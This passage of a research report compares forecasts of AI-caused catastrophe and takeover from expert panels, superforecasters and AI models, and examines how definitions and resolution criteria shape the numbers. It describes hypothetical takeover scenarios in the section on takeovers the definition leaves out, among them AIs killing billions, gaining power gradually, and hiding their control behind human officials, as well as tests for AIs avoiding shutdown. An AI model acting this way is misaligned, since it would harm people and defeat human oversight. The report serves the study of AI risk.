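None of the resolved questions tested whether people can control very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the forecasters' accuracy doesn't help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The absence of an AI catastrophe since 2022 doesn't help either, because hardly anyone in the two groups expected one so soon. Events before 2030 may not help much, since the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the short-term indicators it examined would leave most of the disagreement in place.

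More recent forecasts of AI progress show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how quickly AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to prefer their forecasts of deaths caused by AI.

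### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now collects forecasts from the same experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which has 339 members from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the tournament.

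The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's estimates under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe of this size at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median estimates for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%.

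The experts' risk estimates are five times as high for 2050 and 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. These ratios do not necessarily measure how much danger the speed itself adds. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem in their paper on reciprocal scoring. A forecaster may expect more deaths in a country with a mask mandate because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is already bad. Similarly, an expert might think rapid AI progress is most likely where governments regulate least, in which case part of the extra risk would come from weak regulation. But the experts also said that speed itself adds risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

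The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The median expert gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance of one by then. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

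An estimate of 62% for this event is consistent with 2% for a global catastrophe. The catastrophe threshold, a tenth of humanity, is over 800 million people, about 16 million times the smaller event's death threshold, and an expensive computer failure could meet the damage threshold without killing anyone. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to make the large one less likely because governments would introduce protective rules, a point on which Soares and Carlsmith disagreed. The superforecasters' 70% also shows that they don't regard AI as harmless, and that their low estimates in the tournament were about much larger disasters.

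### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts, launched in September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to AIRO, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation every week.

The first published medians from the four AI models for an AI-caused global catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was the outlier. The choice of models therefore matters a lot. The ensemble's median for 2050 was three times the human experts' 2%, but four models like Opus 5 would have had a median slightly below the experts' figure.

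The Forecasting Research Institute also had the models estimate the risk if AI improved faster than they predicted. Each model forecast the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then assumed the score would be at the 75th percentile of that forecast. This assumption multiplied the estimated risk by 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% estimate for 2030 to about 0.67%.

The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can score only questions that have already resolved, and the tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and opinions about long-run risk. The models can also find the experts' published figures when they search the web. Their forecasts are probably best read as an informed, weekly updated summary of what people have written.

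### Questions about disempowerment

The dashboard's forecast of "AI-enabled human disempowerment" is the closest of the institute's questions to AI takeover. The launch announcement includes only some of the forecasts and omits this one. The phrase could also cover a group of humans using AI to seize power, which is not an AI takeover. The expert panel forecast a similar outcome, giving roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two more of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040.

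In the November 2026 study *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models about an event related to takeover, namely that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The wording comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A writer who quotes the mean as the researchers' view therefore reports a figure about three times the median.

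The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 10% estimate can't be divided between them. It excludes takeovers that are temporary or leave people with a good deal of control, and it has no deadline. Of the models' answers, 88% ranked loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Multiplying 10% by 88% would not give the probability of extinction or disempowerment from that cause, because 88% is the share of answers that ranked it first, not the probability assigned to it.

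Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect training data, including published polls. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, even though none of the models had web access. More expensive models gave higher figures, from 7% for a typical model in the cheapest group to 13.2% in the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models estimate a higher risk, but price is a rough measure of capability.

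### The figures side by side

All the figures below are medians. The years beside the forecasters show when they answered.

| Event | Forecasters | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 12% |
| Same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 2% |
| Same | Panel experts, 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
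| Same, with slow AI progress | Panel experts, 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Same, with rapid AI progress | Panel experts, 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Same | Four AI models, 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| AI causes extinction or a population below 5,000 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |
| Same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |
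| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Panel experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% |
| Same | Panel superforecasters, 2026 | 2050 | 70% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% |
| Same | 241 AI models, 2026 | None | 10% |

Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in the 2022 tournament and 5% in the 2026 panel, although AI had improved faster than most of them expected in between. The drop probably has more to do with whom the institute asked than with anything that happened in those four years. The institute recruited different people for the panel, and the tournament's experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism. The panel's experts also gave a probability five times higher for the scenario with rapid AI progress than for the slow one, which suggests that faster progress would have raised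 estimates rather than lowered them.

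## How definitions and resolution criteria change the numbers

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI only because they had not debated it properly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in which 11 sceptical and 11 concerned forecasters spent eight weeks on the same questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

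Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy had recommended or approved them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how much forecasters in general disagree. The study is more useful for showing how the same people's answers changed with the question.

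### The same forecasters, different events

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as either of these:

- human extinction
- "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100, either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stays below one million.

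The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to policymakers' response to AI risk. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which does not necessarily meet the definition of existential catastrophe.

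The organisers also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. In addition, they asked about a broader set of severe harms caused by misuse of AI or by AI going wrong by itself: extinction, the population falling by more than half, and people's average rating of their lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
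|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the severe harms | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the severe harms | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

With the deadline fixed at 2100, widening the event from extinction or collapse to any severe harm cuts the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 167 to under 5. Much of the ratio therefore depends on which outcomes are included. The sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so their estimate rose about eightfold when outcomes with survivors were included, while the concerned group's rose by little more than half.

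But the gap in percentage points grew, and the groups had partly different harms in mind. The sceptics' median for a collapse in well-being through misuse of AI was 4%, compared with 2% for the concerned group. That outcome need not involve a takeover, so the closer totals don't show that the groups had come to agree about takeover.

Timing accounts for most of the remaining difference on severe harms. The concerned group's median estimates were 35% for the period before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. If the world reached 2100 without any of these harms, the totals would imply roughly a 24% chance of one later for the sceptics and 8% for the concerned group.

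The two groups' dates were even further apart on the question of when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". This was the study's question closest to AI takeover, but it also covered futures in which people willingly defer to AI that serves them well. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

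Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by then. The sceptics expected a long delay before such AI gained real power, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy the systems widely.

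Even with a shared definition and deadline, concerned and sceptical participants still disagreed, mainly about whether AI systems will kill everyone this century without a human telling them to. The concerned group's median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal would give a capable AI reasons to remove humans or take their resources. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no evidence that it was likely. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

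### How much evidence by 2030 would help

The participants and organisers also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the two estimates would move further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%. If testers didn't, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives about a 22% chance that testers find the abilities. On average, then, learning the answer would narrow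 the gap by about one percentage point, or 5%, and only because Yael would worry less if testers didn't find them.

Some of this is unavoidable. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of it rising above 1% by 2030, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. People may also imagine different events when they read the same criteria. If they are told that an AI has resisted shutdown, a concerned forecaster might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture an incident that barely meets the criteria.

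### Takeovers that the definition leaves out

Greenblatt objected that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for a takeover to make the economy collapse. By default, he expected the economy to expand massively and whoever held power to keep some humans alive. This fits his separate estimate that extinction would follow about a quarter of takeovers.

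In one of his examples, AIs kill billions of people in a violent takeover but leave many alive with a tiny share of the world's resources, which could still support an enormous population. In another, AIs win legal rights and gradually acquire most wealth and power through their work, without killing anyone. In a third, they kill all but a few hundred thousand people, keep some of them frozen, and restore a human population later. The population would then fall below the study's threshold, but it would not stay below it for a million years.

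For someone who shares Greenblatt's view, a 5% forecast on the study's question would correspond to about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe through takeover. The same conversion would turn the concerned group's 20% forecast into 80%, so they evidently didn't share his view. Their 32% forecast for the death of most people was also not much higher than their 20% for extinction or collapse, which suggests they expected few survivors. Greenblatt acknowledged this difference.

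He suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. These AIs must also either not be humanity's intended successors, or be so misaligned that the people who appointed them would regret doing so. This definition would count a takeover even if the economy were booming, but would exclude a successful handover. However, a judge would have to assess what the AIs could do and what people would have thought, and neither is directly observable.

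The institute replied that it had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but after interviewing experts, it could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for a permanent dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered. The institute welcomed Greenblatt's suggestions for future questions and agreed that AI control of resources and power was the key thing to define.

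The reply is reasonable, but GDP and population thresholds make the question clearer without making it much easier to resolve, because nobody can confirm that a collapse has lasted a million years in time to pay a forecaster.

### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Small changes in wording can affect estimates even when the outcome stays the same. Kauk's question came from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. That survey gave different respondents different versions of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment.

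| Cause and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about losing control is narrower than the general one, since it leaves out cases such as people deliberately using AI to wipe out humanity. A consistent person could not give it a higher probability, yet its median was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. People also favour round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means of the two questions differ much less. A twofold difference between two surveys may therefore reflect wording alone.

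### Why takeover questions are hard to resolve

The usual way to test a forecast is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this does not fully work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to judge the forecasts.

Betting fails for a related reason. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100 still has no reason to buy a contract that pays $1 if that happens, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. Sellers, however, would profit at any price, since they would never have to pay out. The price would therefore stay near zero whatever traders believed.

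The person who expects doom could instead take the money now and repay it with interest if the world survives. But the repayment depends heavily on ordinary interest rates, so it is hard to tell a 10% chance of extinction from a one-point difference in interest rates. At 4% a year, a $100 loan grows to $148 in ten years. A lender who saw a 10% chance of extinction in that time would need about $164 instead, while a 5% interest rate with no risk of extinction gives $163.

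If people survive a takeover, someone could in principle settle bets on whether it had happened, but control is hard to observe. As with gradual disempowerment, human officials might still appear to be in charge. An AI that had taken power might have good reason to keep up that appearance, and the people deciding whether a takeover had happened might rely on the same AI for information.

### Nearer events as indicators

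One workaround is to ask about smaller events that people would be able to observe. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One of the most informative was about "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. According to Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, any one of these events is enough for a "yes":

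- **Assets:** AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's people from all or a non-trivial part of their money for a year or more, or block domestic owners' access to assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- **Voting:** AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- **Movement:** AI systems restrict the travel of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months.
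- **Internet:** AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of a population for at least three months.
- **Housing and work:** AI systems legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain homes or jobs for at least a year.

These criteria are much easier to check than "AI controls the world", but they describe a different outcome. Manifold notes that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime, more than one for every hundred people in the country. If an AI system made similar decisions and the freezes lasted a year, the question could resolve "yes" because of a badly designed fraud filter. An AI that controlled a government through cooperative officials might meet none of the criteria. One commenter on the market objected that most people would take the phrase to mean an AI taking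 over a national government.

The question was also only slightly informative. Eight superforecasters rated its answer, on average, at 3.55% of the information they would get from learning whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. That was still much higher than the 0.28% scored by the best of the popular questions on existing forecasting platforms. But McCaslin and colleagues measured how far each indicator changed forecasts of extinction, with a threshold of 5,000 survivors, so a good warning sign of a takeover that spared people could have scored badly.

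Precise criteria can also fail to capture the idea that made a question interesting. Both groups in the 2023 follow-up thought it was important whether AI systems with different goals would all seek power or resources. The organisers turned this into a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it by 2030, but the answer would not have changed the median forecaster's view in either group. One participant complained that his forecast depended almost entirely on who decided what counted as a demonstration.

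### Asking what other people will conclude

Another workaround is to ask forecasters to predict what a group of people will say later. This resembles the reciprocal scoring used in the tournament, but the result is easy to misread.

In 2025 the institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the closest to reality at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these as the chances that experts gave to the scenarios, then corrected its wording after readers objected.

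A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although only the second thinks "rapid" has any chance of winning the vote. Panelists also choose the closest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that everything in that description has come true.

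The mistake also matters for risk estimates. Combining the panel's later estimates of catastrophe under rapid and slow progress into an overall risk would require weighting them by the probability of each scenario, and the 23% and 28% are not probabilities.

Forecasters also have to trust the people whose opinions decide the question. In the 2023 follow-up, one question was whether experts chosen by the concerned side would agree by 2030 that someone had solved AI alignment in principle. Agreement would have lowered the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median would have stayed at 0.1%. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

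### Are the figures worth exchanging?

These problems have led some people to reject p(doom) figures altogether. *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the term is ambiguous. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, objects that a number reveals too little about how someone thinks the world works. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

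Harford, an economist and columnist, questions whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. He observes that people often make predictions for small talk, attention or reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless for making a decision. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Likewise, a government that correctly put the probability of "doom" at 10% would still not know whether to prepare for engineered pandemics, rogue AI systems or a slow loss of control.

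Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues for numerical forecasts in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). He says policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Participants in a hearing on AI risk already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. One person may call a 2% risk "high" while another reserves the word for 40%. Published estimates give them a common starting point, much as regular surveys of inflation forecasts do for economists.

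Karger's argument is strongest for carefully defined questions. He says the tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions because people using different definitions can hardly disagree properly. He also accepts that officials are right to want explanations with the numbers. Harford's criticism applies mainly to figures given with neither a careful definition nor an explanation.

The 2023 follow-up gives some support to both of them. Asking for numbers revealed that the sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100, and that they were more worried than the concerned group about some kinds of misuse. But those findings came from asking about several events and periods, and they don't appear in the headline figures of 0.12% and 20%. People who give very different probabilities may also still favour similar policies. One sceptic thought governments should respond in the same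 way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.
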